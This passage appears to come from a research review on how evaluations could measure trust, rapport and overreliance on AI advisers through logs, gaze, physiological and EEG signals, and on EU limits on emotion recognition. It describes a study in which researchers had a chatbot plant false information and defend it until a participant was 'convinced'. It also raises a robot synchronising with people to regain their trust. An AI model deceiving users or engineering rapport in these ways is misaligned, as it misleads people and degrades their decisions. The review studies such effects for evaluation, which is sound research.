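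These two uses conflict because if a robot deliberately moves in step with someone to win back their trust, their synchrony is no longer independent evidence that the person trusts it. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. In the gas-pipe task, people had good reason to lose trust in robots that had stopped answering. Webb and Hunt recognise that people can trust a robot too much, and their plan includes warnings to reduce trust when a task may be beyond the robot.

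### Synchrony between human teammates

An AI can also affect how the people in a team coordinate. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) studied this with a task in which three pilots steer a virtual spacecraft through rings. Ten teams had three people, and another 12 had two people and "Alice". The researchers introduced Alice as an advanced AI, but she was really an experimenter with an altered voice who knew the task well.

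The teams with Alice passed fewer rings than the all-human teams (p = 0.0001), even though they included an expert. The difference was significant in the second and third sessions but not in the first. The people on Alice's teams talked less and pressed their controls more often, perhaps to make up for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings. Yet their trust in Alice rose over the three sessions (p < 0.001), and by the third they rated Alice about as helpful as the all-human teams rated the person in the same role.

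The researchers also measured brain synchrony between the two human pilots who controlled the craft's direction. In the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second), synchrony was higher in the teams with Alice (p = 0.026). It was slightly lower in the faster alpha and beta bands, but not significantly overall. The paper emphasises the lower alpha and beta synchrony because stronger synchrony in those bands was associated with better performance in the all-human teams. Someone who looked only at theta could have concluded that the AI brought its human teammates closer together, so researchers need to choose a band before they see the results.

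The experiment does not establish that believing Alice was an AI caused the poor performance. The researchers tested the two kinds of team in separate phases and did not assign people to them at random. Alice also had an altered voice and used an ordinary monitor, while the human pilots wore headsets. A fairer experiment would introduce the same expert, with the same voice and equipment, as a human to some teams and as an AI to others.

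Alice was a skilled pilot, so people who came to trust her more may have been judging her more accurately. But the teams did not improve significantly over the sessions (p = 0.061), so rising trust in a teammate was a poor guide to how well the team was doing.

### Can findings from human pairs carry over?

None of these studies tests whether people who are more in sync with an AI make more accurate decisions with it, and I found no other study that does. Any argument for such a link therefore has to rely on research on human pairs and teams, where the evidence is already thin.

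*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies that compared how people respond to a human partner and to an artificial one, such as a robot or virtual character, that performs equally well. The review gives some indication of how far findings about human partners apply to artificial ones. A negative effect in the table means that the response was weaker or less favourable with the artificial partner.

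| Response | Effect (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social alignment | −0.004 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Reported trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Finding the partner likeable | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Finding the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

In the review, people aligned with artificial partners about as much as with humans, which gives some support for using the same measures for both. But "social alignment" here combines synchrony with taking a partner's advice, feeling at one with them and choosing how close to stand, so the estimate for synchrony alone could differ. No study of generative AI met the review's criteria, and most of the experiments involved a single meeting between two partners. The evidence on felt rapport is even weaker, because it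 comes from only three studies and is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

People also found artificial partners clearly less likeable, although they aligned with them just as much. The two estimates draw on different sets of studies, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that alignment is not a simple proxy for liking.

Even if human pairs and human-AI pairs showed equal synchrony on average, synchrony could predict accuracy for the human pairs and not for the human-AI pairs. Two people may match each other's words because they are working out a shared view of a problem, while a person and a chatbot may match just as closely because the chatbot copies the person's wording and the person wants to be understood.

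The benefit of knowing how sure a partner is seems most likely to carry over to AI partners. An AI could express its confidence without any synchrony, but this would help only if its confidence tracked its accuracy. The AIs' confidence in the trivia tournaments did not track their accuracy well, so agreeing on a common vocabulary for confidence would not have helped those teams much.

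## Which implicit measures could evaluations use?

Besides measuring synchrony, an evaluation of a chatbot could log how often users check its answers, track their eye movements, attach sensors to their skin or test their automatic associations with machines, all without asking them how they feel. Most research on these measures is about predicting trust, because engineers want to monitor it continuously without interrupting people with questionnaires. Very little of it is about felt rapport, and few of the studies score whether people's decisions were right.

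*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing measures by the part of the trust process they capture. Questionnaires capture how trustworthy a machine seems and how trusting a person is in general. Questionnaires and bodily signals can both capture the attitude of trust. Behavioural measures capture the next step, taking the risk of relying on the machine. The paper lists no trust measure for the final step, the outcome, which depends on the machine's accuracy as well as the person's trust. An implicit measure therefore cannot show by itself whether someone relies on an AI at the right moments.

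### Behaviour logs

Logs are usually the easiest source of implicit measures, because the software people use to consult an AI can record what they do with its answers. The simplest of these measures is the override rate, the share of the AI's advice that a person rejects. Like the agreement rate, it doesn't account for whether the advice was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares ways of presenting advice that an AI bases on several kinds of data. The AI was right on 75 per cent of trials, and participants overrode its advice on 30.5 per cent. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice, so the override rate alone isn't evidence of healthy scepticism. Participants overrode 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice, so their discrimination (the difference between the two rates) was only about 11 percentage points.

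| Interface | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined recommendation | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Advice broken down and explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

People overrode less advice with the second interface, but they were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong.

In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues scored each decision to mute an AI by how far it was from the best possible moment. Teams chose that moment only 9 per cent of the time. Most muted too late, but 18 per cent of decisions came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a round of 20. A count of mutes would have treated both mistakes as equal distrust. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) proposes a similar score for any series of logged decisions, which measures the reward a person lost by relying on the AI at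 the wrong times. Both scores come close to measuring discrimination, but researchers can calculate them only if they know what the best decisions would have been.

The same problem affects records of checking. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and two users each look up 40 of its answers. The first user picks at random and so checks about 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones, or 40 per cent of each. The second checks 28 right answers and 12 wrong ones, or 35 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Both check equally often, but only the second is more likely to check an answer when it is wrong. The useful measure is the gap between the two rates, which is zero for the first user and 25 percentage points for the second. In the quiz experiment, people opened web pages about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, with no detectable gap.

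Many experiments don't record whether people check the AI's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies of how people deal with AI errors and marks whether each measured scepticism, verification or reliance. Some measured only reliance, including one in which members of the public used a language model to identify a medical condition. These studies can't show whether people who accepted an error had checked for one.

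Logs can also show what people do after an error. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors, and that it made no significant difference whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks. A general fall in use is a crude response, since someone who has seen an AI fail only on hard tasks could reasonably keep using it for easy ones. A better measure would be whether people become more careful with the kinds of question the AI got wrong. Either measure works only if people notice the errors, which they often can't do without feedback.

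### Copying, editing and pausing

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in much finer detail. They gave 77 people a GPT-4-based chatbot that they had instructed to include false information. Participants ranked 15 items by their value for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the ranking, the researchers compared how well each person did with and without the chatbot. For the other tasks, they counted how many of the chatbot's planted errors ended up in the person's work.

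A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. A program then split the records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar segments. Some groups came mostly from people who had relied too much on the chatbot, and others from people who had not.

| Task | More overreliance | Less overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Five or six copy-and-pastes a minute, without editing | One to three a minute, sometimes with editing |
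| Summary | Quick scrolling, then pasting a long block | Small edits in specific places |
| Summary and trip | No clear pattern | Reading the task page carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Returning to the chatbot's list for each item | Reading the list first, then ranking alone |
| Ranking | A long pause, then typing a question to the chatbot | No clear pattern |

The last row shows why time before acceptance can mislead as a measure. A long pause looks like careful thought, whether the person then checks the answer or gives in to the chatbot. The nine people in this group seem to have had doubts, but they took them back to the chatbot, which the researchers had told to defend its errors. One participant raised a disagreement with it and reported that "it convinced me". Evaluations that time the pause therefore also need to record what the person did next.

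Very short acceptance times are easier to interpret. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes about 75 seconds to read, so someone who pastes it after ten seconds has not read it all. Researchers should therefore divide the time by the length of the answer. Even then, a fast acceptance may come from someone who already knew the answer and only wanted help wording it.

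These patterns may help detect overreliance, but they are not yet a working test for it. The program found 154 groups of similar behaviour, and Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose average overreliance was similar in the data used to form the groups and in held-back data. Because they used the held-back data to choose the groups, those data cannot also serve as an independent test. The researchers give no figure for how well the patterns identify overreliance in new people, and they acknowledge having too little data to build a predictive model.

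The patterns may also reflect agreement in general. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs copies the chatbot's true statements along with its false ones, but the researchers counted only the false ones. Other motives can produce the same log. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so some may have copied text to save time. Ibrahim and colleagues point out in their paper on measuring overreliance that people also rely on AI to reduce their workload or explore what it can do.

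Collecting such data is fairly cheap. Participants used their own computers and received $25 for about an hour and a half, so paying all 77 would have cost a little under $2,000. Designing tasks with planted errors and scoring the results costs more.

### Language in the chat

Transcripts are even easier to collect, since every conversation produces one. Evaluators can easily score how closely a user's words match the chatbot's, but such matching may come from the AI's design or the user's doubts about being understood, and nobody has shown that it predicts better decisions.

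What users ask for may be more informative. In the ranking task, one of Liu and colleagues' participants with low overreliance asked the chatbot about conditions on the Moon and used the answers to rank the items. Some participants with high overreliance asked it for the finished ranking and mostly kept it. An evaluator could use a language model to classify messages, then calculate what share ask for facts or reasons and what share ask for a final answer.

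This measure is still only an idea, based on a few people's accounts of what they did. Challenging questions don't reliably show independence, because people who were about to give in asked them too, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator would have to follow each challenge to the final decision and note whether the AI had been right.

The wording of a chat might reflect felt rapport, for example through thanks, jokes or the kind of personal disclosure that went with closeness in the German experiment. But people can also be polite out of habit, and they can type curt commands to a system they enjoy using.

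### Gaze

An eye tracker, usually placed below the screen, uses a camera to follow where a person looks. Software divides the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. To measure how much a person monitors the AI, researchers mark areas of the screen, such as the AI's advice and the evidence behind it, and calculate the share of fixations in each.

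*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used this method with a program that advises on hospital shift plans. The median share of fixations on the shift plan itself was 71.2 per cent when the advice came without explanations and 63.5 per cent when it came with them (p = 0.007). The paper interprets this as a sign that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. A simpler interpretation is that explanations gave people more to read, which would lower the plan's share of fixations even if people looked at it for as long as before. Researchers who want to measure monitoring should therefore report the time spent on the evidence as well as its share of fixations.

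Which material people look at also matters. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more. An evaluation that counted all reading as careful checking would not distinguish between these groups.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, tested whether gaze can predict trust. They had 40 people read 12 short health texts, each labelled as written by either human professionals or AI, and rate how much they trusted each one. They then trained models to tell high ratings from low ones, testing each model on one person after training it on the others, and repeating this for every participant. The best model that used only gaze was right 73 per cent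 of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

This is a fair test on new people, but the figure is probably somewhat high. The researchers tried ten kinds of model, each with and without bodily signals, and the results ranged from 51 to 73 per cent. The best of 20 results probably owes something to luck. They also tracked gaze on the trust questionnaire. People who gave lower ratings moved their eyes around it more, so a model could partly have detected hesitation over the questions instead of a reaction to the text.

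Longer looks at the label that named the source were associated with more trust, although one could just as easily have expected them to signal suspicion. Participants were not asked to make a decision based on the texts, so the experiment provides no evidence about agreement or discrimination.

An accuracy of 73 per cent would also be too low to warn individual users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users trust an AI too much, and a gaze model classifies 73 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag 73 of the 100, but also 243 of the other 900, so fewer than one in four of its warnings would be correct. The same model could still help compare two versions of a chatbot, because errors about individuals matter less in an average over many people.

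Eye movements also change with how well a person is coping with a task. *Signals of Success and Struggle* (2026) predicted task performance from people's eyes and heart activity, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 for people whose data wasn't used in training. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each category, so a model can't score well by always guessing the more common one. A gaze pattern that seems to show trust in an AI might therefore occur because the person finds the task easy.

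A good eye tracker is expensive and normally keeps the participant at a desk, but little data is lost. Sun and colleagues had usable gaze recordings from 38 of their 40 participants. Eye tracking is harder outside a laboratory, where, as Webb and Hunt note, a robot's human teammates would have to wear the sensors.

### Skin, heart and muscles

Skin conductance rises when a person is aroused. Heart-rate variability measures how much the time between heartbeats changes. A common version takes the differences between successive intervals, squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root. If three successive intervals last 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −40, and the result is

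$$\sqrt{\frac{50^2 + (-40)^2}{2}} \approx 45 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

Higher variability often goes with lower arousal. Neither signal is specific to trust, because a difficult question, a cup of coffee or a warm room can change them too.

Sun and colleagues recorded both signals, along with skin temperature, and found that none correlated significantly with trust. Adding them to the gaze data did not help the best model distinguish high trust from low, though it helped to predict the exact rating. People's heart-rate variability and skin temperature were both higher when the source was labeled as AI, but the researchers interpreted the higher variability as lower arousal and the higher temperature as a possible sign of more arousal or stress.

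Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, report much better results with a robot. Thirty people took turns with an automatic system at stacking blocks with a robotic arm, and rated their trust after each block. A model that combined heart, skin and muscle signals with a measure of the stack's stability classified trust as low, medium or high with 81.1 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 78.5 per cent with the bodily signals alone and 73.1 per cent with the stability measure alone.

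However, the researchers do not state whether they tested the model on people whose data was not used in training. They cut the recordings into short windows and gave every window between two ratings the same trust score. If windows from one person appeared in both the training and test data, the model could score well by recognising that person's heartbeat or the moment in the task.

Workload is another possible confound. Participants trusted the robot most, and reported the greatest mental effort, in the hardest version of the task, where the camera images were upside down. The model may therefore have detected effort rather than trust. In a task where greater effort made people trust the machine less, the same model could mistake low trust for high trust.

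In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, Shamszare and Choudhury (2025) used facial images and skin conductance to predict early trust in recommendations from an AI or a person in a simulated health app for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and found that combining the two measures improved prediction. They suggest that an AI could use such signals to adjust its responses and keep trust at the right level. That level depends on how reliable the AI's advice is, so the AI would also need an estimate of its own reliability.

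Sensors require more equipment and staff time than logs, and they lose more data. Sun and colleagues had to exclude the skin conductance recordings of six of their 40 participants. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) notes that questionnaires remain the most common way to measure trust in robots because they are cheap and easy to repeat, while bodily signals are hard to interpret.

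### Pupils and brain responses

Pupils widen with mental effort and arousal as well as in dim light. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) recorded pupil size and brain activity (EEG) while 30 people used three music recommenders. Before each song, a recommender predicted whether the person would like it. The three recommenders were right 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Participants did not know these figures, but from the first ten songs they gave higher trust ratings to the more accurate recommenders. Theta-band activity over the front of the brain did not follow the order of accuracy.

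| Recommender's accuracy | Trust | Theta activity before the song |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Highest | Lowest |
| 50% | Middle | Highest |
| 20% | Lowest | Middle |

Theta activity may reflect uncertainty. If it simply measured distrust, it should have been highest for the least accurate recommender. A recommender that is wrong 80 per cent of the time is useful to anyone who learns to expect the opposite of its predictions, and a model of the participants' learning suggested that they did so. The evidence for the uncertainty interpretation is limited, because theta activity did not differ significantly between the 50 and 20 per cent recommenders. Either way, an evaluator who used theta to measure trust could not have distinguished a useless recommender from one that was usually wrong.

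The pupil results were weaker. Pupil size did not differ between recommenders before the song. During the song, it depended on a combination of the recommender's accuracy, its prediction and the person's taste, but the paper's text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for this effect.

EEG may be more useful for detecting whether people notice an AI's errors. When someone watches another person or a machine make a mistake, their brain typically produces a negative voltage followed by a positive one. Cheung and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people watched automated agents do a simple visual task. The positive response to errors was smaller when people trusted the agent less or when it was less reliable, perhaps because its mistakes were less surprising.

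In principle, this signal could help separate people who overlook errors from those who notice them but accept the answer anyway, which a log cannot do. If a person's brain responds more strongly to wrong answers than to right ones, the person has probably noticed a problem. But viewers in these experiments could work out the right answer themselves, whereas someone who believes a chatbot's false medical claim has no reason to react to it as an error. Nobody appears to have tested the method with long chatbot answers, where it is also unclear at which word the error begins.

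*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) also used EEG and eye tracking, in this case to predict how well people understood what was happening in a complex task. The model accounted for about half of the variation in their total situation awareness scores on data it had not seen (predictive $Q^2$ of 0.48). Understanding the situation could help someone catch an AI's mistakes, so it might be more useful to measure than trust, but the study did not test that.

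EEG requires participants to wear electrodes on their heads and keep fairly still. Even then, recordings can fail, as they did for almost half the teams in the virtual spacecraft experiment.

The table shows how well signals of the eyes, body and brain performed, and whether the models faced new people.

| Study | Signals | What they predicted | Result | New people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Gaze | High or low reported trust | 73% correct | Yes |
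| Sun and colleagues | Gaze and body | Three levels of reported trust | 63% correct | Yes |
| Guo, Fan and colleagues | Heart, skin, muscles and task performance | Three levels of reported trust | 81.1% correct | Not stated |
| *Signals of Success and Struggle* | Eyes and heart | Task performance | 0.86 balanced accuracy | Yes |
| *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* | EEG and eyes | Situation awareness | $Q^2$ of 0.48 | New data, perhaps not new people |

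None of these models predicted overreliance or discrimination.

### Implicit attitude tests

An implicit attitude test measures how readily a person links two ideas. In the best-known version, the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, the same key might stand for "machine" and "good", and in another for "machine" and "bad". People who are faster when machines share a key with good things have a more positive implicit attitude to machines. The score is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of response times across both rounds. If someone averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 850 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, the score is 0.5.

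Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) applied this to automation in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*. Participants took the test and filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust machines, then screened X-ray images with an automated aid. The two measures did not correlate significantly, so the test measured something the questionnaire missed. When it was unclear how well the aid was performing, people with more positive implicit attitudes trusted it more, even after accounting for their questionnaire scores. When the aid made obvious errors, people who scored high on both measures trusted it more.

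Participants took the test before the task, so the aid's performance could not have influenced their scores. This is an advantage over many of the trust studies. The finding about unclear performance is also relevant to chatbots, because users often cannot see their errors. But the result concerns reported trust, not the accuracy of people's decisions, and a general attitude to automation differs from rapport with one chatbot. Researchers could compare people's associations with a particular chatbot before and after a conversation, but a change would show only that people had come to like it more or less.

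The test takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer, so it costs little. Its main weakness is that an individual's score can change considerably from one sitting to the next, so it is better suited to comparing groups than to assessing one user.

### Consent and the law

Implicit measures make consent difficult because they can reveal things that people have not chosen to report. A volunteer who agrees to wear a heart monitor may not expect a program to estimate how much they like a chatbot. But if researchers explain everything beforehand, people may check the AI's answers more than they normally would. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants what the equipment records before they start, then explain the exact purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A browser extension that records typing and copying could also capture passwords or private messages unless researchers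 restrict it to the pages in the study.

The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI systems at work and in education to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or heartbeat, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

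Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 allow a program to infer emotions from the wording of a text, but not from the way someone types. Software may follow where students look during an online exam, but it may not use their eyes to detect anxiety. Recording whether employees checked a source or overrode an AI therefore carries much less legal risk than estimating their comfort from their faces.

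It is less clear whether the ban covers trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but Kohn and colleagues describe it as partly an emotion. Felt rapport is probably closer to an emotion, because it includes liking. A company that used bodily signals to monitor either one in its staff would be taking a legal risk.

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university could run an experiment with volunteers that an employer could not repeat with its workforce. Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people it is used on. Data protection law also applies. Heart recordings can count as health data, which have special protection, and employees may not be free to refuse when their employer asks for consent.

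### Grading the measures

Logs are the sensible place to start for most evaluations because they are cheap and researchers can use them to separate how people handled right answers from how they handled wrong ones. Sensors are worth adding mainly when they could supply something a log cannot, such as whether a person noticed an error before accepting it. In the table, "gap" means that none of the studies described here tested the link in people using an AI.

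| Measure | Felt rapport | Agreement | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides and switches | Weak: people may like an AI more and follow it less | Yes, directly | Yes, if split by right and wrong advice |
| Checking sources | Gap | Unclear: people who trusted the AI checked less | Not in the quiz, where people checked right and wrong answers equally |
| Copying and editing | Gap | Partly: linked to accepting wrong output | Gap |
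| Time before accepting | Gap | Unclear: long pauses can precede acceptance | Gap |
| Use after errors | Gap | Partly: people use the AI less | Promising: trivia experts muted weaker AIs more |
| Matching the AI's words | No clear link | Gap | Gap |
| Kinds of question asked | Gap | A few participants' accounts only | Gap |
| Gaze | Gap, though it predicts reported trust | Gap | Gap |
| Skin conductance and heart-rate variability | Gap, with mixed results for trust | Gap | Gap |
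| Pupil size | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| EEG responses to AI errors | Gap | Gap | Gap, but plausible where people can recognise the error |
| Implicit attitude tests | Gap, though they predict reported trust | Gap | Gap |

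## How could an evaluation check that an implicit measure is valid?

Almost no one has tested whether an implicit measure predicts discrimination, and doing so takes a carefully designed experiment.

### A crossed experiment

Researchers would randomly give half the participants a warm AI and the other half a neutral one. They would also choose at random which questions the AI gets wrong. Both versions would give the same answers, so tone and accuracy would vary independently.

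Participants would answer each question before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers could then exclude cases where the person and the AI already agreed, because they can't measure reliance from those cases, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Scoring the participants' first answers and the AI's answers would also show how well each performs alone. Another group could see the advice immediately, to check whether answering first changes how people use it.

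Researchers have to take the implicit measure before the decisions it is meant to predict. Otherwise a run of good advice could raise both the measure and the person's accuracy. They could record heart rate or wording during a short conversation before the questions begin. Some measures, such as how fast people paste an answer, can be taken only after the AI has given advice, so researchers would use behaviour on early questions to predict decisions on later ones.

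Recording the answers people give alone also allows a tougher comparison. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared people who saw AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the advice, settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, although it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. If people who feel rapport with an AI are no more accurate than this procedure, their conversations have added little beyond what separate answers could provide.

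### A model that separates agreement from discrimination

For the questions on which person and AI first disagree, researchers can fit a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{agree})}{1-P(\text{agree})} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{correct} + b_2 M + b_3\,(M \times \text{correct}).$$

Here "agree" means that the person switches to the AI's answer, and "correct" is +0.5 for right advice and −0.5 for wrong advice. $M$ is the implicit measure, scaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The coefficient $b_1$ is how much more readily a person with average $M$ accepts right advice than wrong advice. $b_2$ is how acceptance changes with $M$, averaged over right and wrong advice, and $b_3$ is how the difference in acceptance between right and wrong advice changes with $M$.

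If $b_2$ is above zero and $b_3$ is near zero, $M$ tracks readiness to agree. If $b_3$ is above zero, $M$ tracks discrimination. A negative $b_3$ would be a warning sign, because people with high scores would be worse at telling right advice from wrong. (Some researchers code "correct" as 1 and 0 instead. $b_2$ then describes wrong advice only, so a paper needs to state its coding.)

Berger and colleagues' data give realistic starting values. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong, which gives $b_0 = -1.02$ and $b_1 = 0.72$. Every 1,000 cases included about 210 disagreements in which the AI was right and about 130 in which it was wrong. The table shows what two hypothetical measures would imply for someone who scores one standard deviation above average.

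| Person | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Right final answers in 340 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $M$ | 34% | 20% | 175 |
| High $M$, readiness to agree ($b_2 = 0.5$, $b_3 = 0$) | 46% | 29% | 189 |
| High $M$, discrimination ($b_2 = 0$, $b_3 = 1$) | 46% | 13% | 209 |

Both measures predict the same acceptance of right advice, and both predict better decisions, because the AI was right in most disagreements. Only the wrong advice shows which is which. (The second row's gap of 17 percentage points, up from 14, comes only from the log-odds scale.)

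The full analysis would also include the AI's tone and its interaction with "correct". Without these terms, $M$ could seem to predict agreement only because it differs between people who talked to the warm AI and people who didn't. The model should also allow people to differ in how readily they agree and how well they discriminate, and questions to differ in difficulty.

### Why the interaction needs more data

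$M$ has one slope for right advice and another for wrong advice. $b_2$ is the average of the two slopes and $b_3$ is the difference between them. If each slope has a standard error of $s$, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{2}$ and that of the difference is $s\sqrt{2}$, which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so estimating $b_3$ as precisely as $b_2$ takes four times as many trials. If $b_3$ is also half the size of $b_2$, detecting it as reliably as $b_2$ takes 16 times as many.

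*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* shows the same arithmetic in real results. The effect of advice on accuracy at one level of stakes had a standard error of 0.019. The difference in that effect between the two levels had a standard error of 0.027, about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Averaging the effect over both levels would have given a standard error about half that of the difference.

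Suppose people answering yes/no questions alone are right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right half the time, and people adopt its advice at the rates Berger and colleagues found. An evaluation would then need roughly 370 answers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a $b_2$ of 0.5. For the same chance of detecting $b_3$, it would need about 1,500 answers if $b_3$ is 0.5, and about 6,000 if $b_3$ is 0.25, which is 200 people answering 30 questions each.

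Even these figures are too low, because they treat every answer as independent. If researchers measure $M$ once per person, asking each person more questions cannot make up for having few people. The sensor experiments on trust had 30 to 40 participants, which would be enough to detect only a very large interaction.

### Ruling out other explanations

A measure could pass this test and still be redundant. To check, researchers should first predict agreement from a rapport questionnaire, a trust questionnaire, the difficulty of each question and the AI's recent accuracy, with each of these interacting with "correct". They should then add $M$ and see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, a questionnaire works as well and takes less effort.

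Hard questions widen people's pupils and also make advice harder to judge, so pupil size could seem to predict how well people tell good advice from bad when it only reflects how hard the questions are. The share of people who answer a question correctly without advice is a good estimate of its difficulty.

The predictions also have to hold for people whose data wasn't used to build the predictive model. These people should include experts, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Researchers should also hold out all the data from some AI models, because a score based on shared wording, for example, might work with one chatbot and fail with another that copies its users more.

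A sham partner can show whether a measure depends on the interaction. For synchrony, researchers can pair each user's record with the AI's side of someone else's conversation about the same question, much as researchers on human teams build false groups. They can also do this live, by giving some participants replies that were written for another person, without telling them. These replies keep the same facts and tone but don't respond to what the participant says. If $M$ is just as high with the sham partner and predicts just as well, it reflects the task or the person's own state, not coordination with the AI. It might still help predict good decisions, but it would not be a measure of rapport.

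### Acting on a trust signal

A signal that tracks only readiness to agree could still be useful if the AI responded to it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

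When doctors rated their trust higher, they were more likely to accept the next piece of advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent at other times.

The researchers then had the AI change its behaviour when trust was very low or very high. The table compares this AI with one that never adapted, on problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

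| Trust rating | What the AI did | Result at that level of trust |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Explained why its answer was right | Underreliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Gave reasons its answer might be wrong | Overreliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Above 8 | Made people wait 10 seconds before deciding | Less misplaced reliance, higher accuracy |
| 4 or lower | Displayed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds | No clear benefit |

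A further experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1. Adapting its explanations reduced underreliance at low trust from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent, and overreliance at high trust from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent. Srinivasan and Thomason also add the two rates together, which equals one minus discrimination. Across the moments of low and high trust, this sum fell from 83.5 to 68.2 per cent, so discrimination rose from about 17 to 32 percentage points. The explanations therefore did more than raise or lower people's overall reliance on the AI.

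The evidence that timing matters is fairly good, because giving explanations on every problem helped less and sometimes did harm. But no group received explanations just as often but at random moments, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing them rarely. The interventions could also have changed people's later trust, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may have come from different kinds of people. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and everyone learned the right answer after each problem, which seldom happens in ordinary use.

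The AI also relied entirely on people's own reports of their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of earlier answers, their five methods correlated with the ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51 in new sessions. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Asking for a rating after every problem made little difference to accuracy, which was 61.9 per cent with the question and 60.2 per cent without. A single question is therefore a strong alternative to any implicit measure. It is also cheap, since the whole series of experiments cost about $2,500.

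### What current evaluations measure

Most existing evaluations of overreliance lack some part of this design. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in which they saw only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later. Adding greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised ratings of the AI's warmth by 33 per cent but reliance by only 1.7 per cent. Perceived competence predicted reliance better than perceived warmth did. The game directly measures willingness to rely, but it cannot measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, because players never saw the answers.

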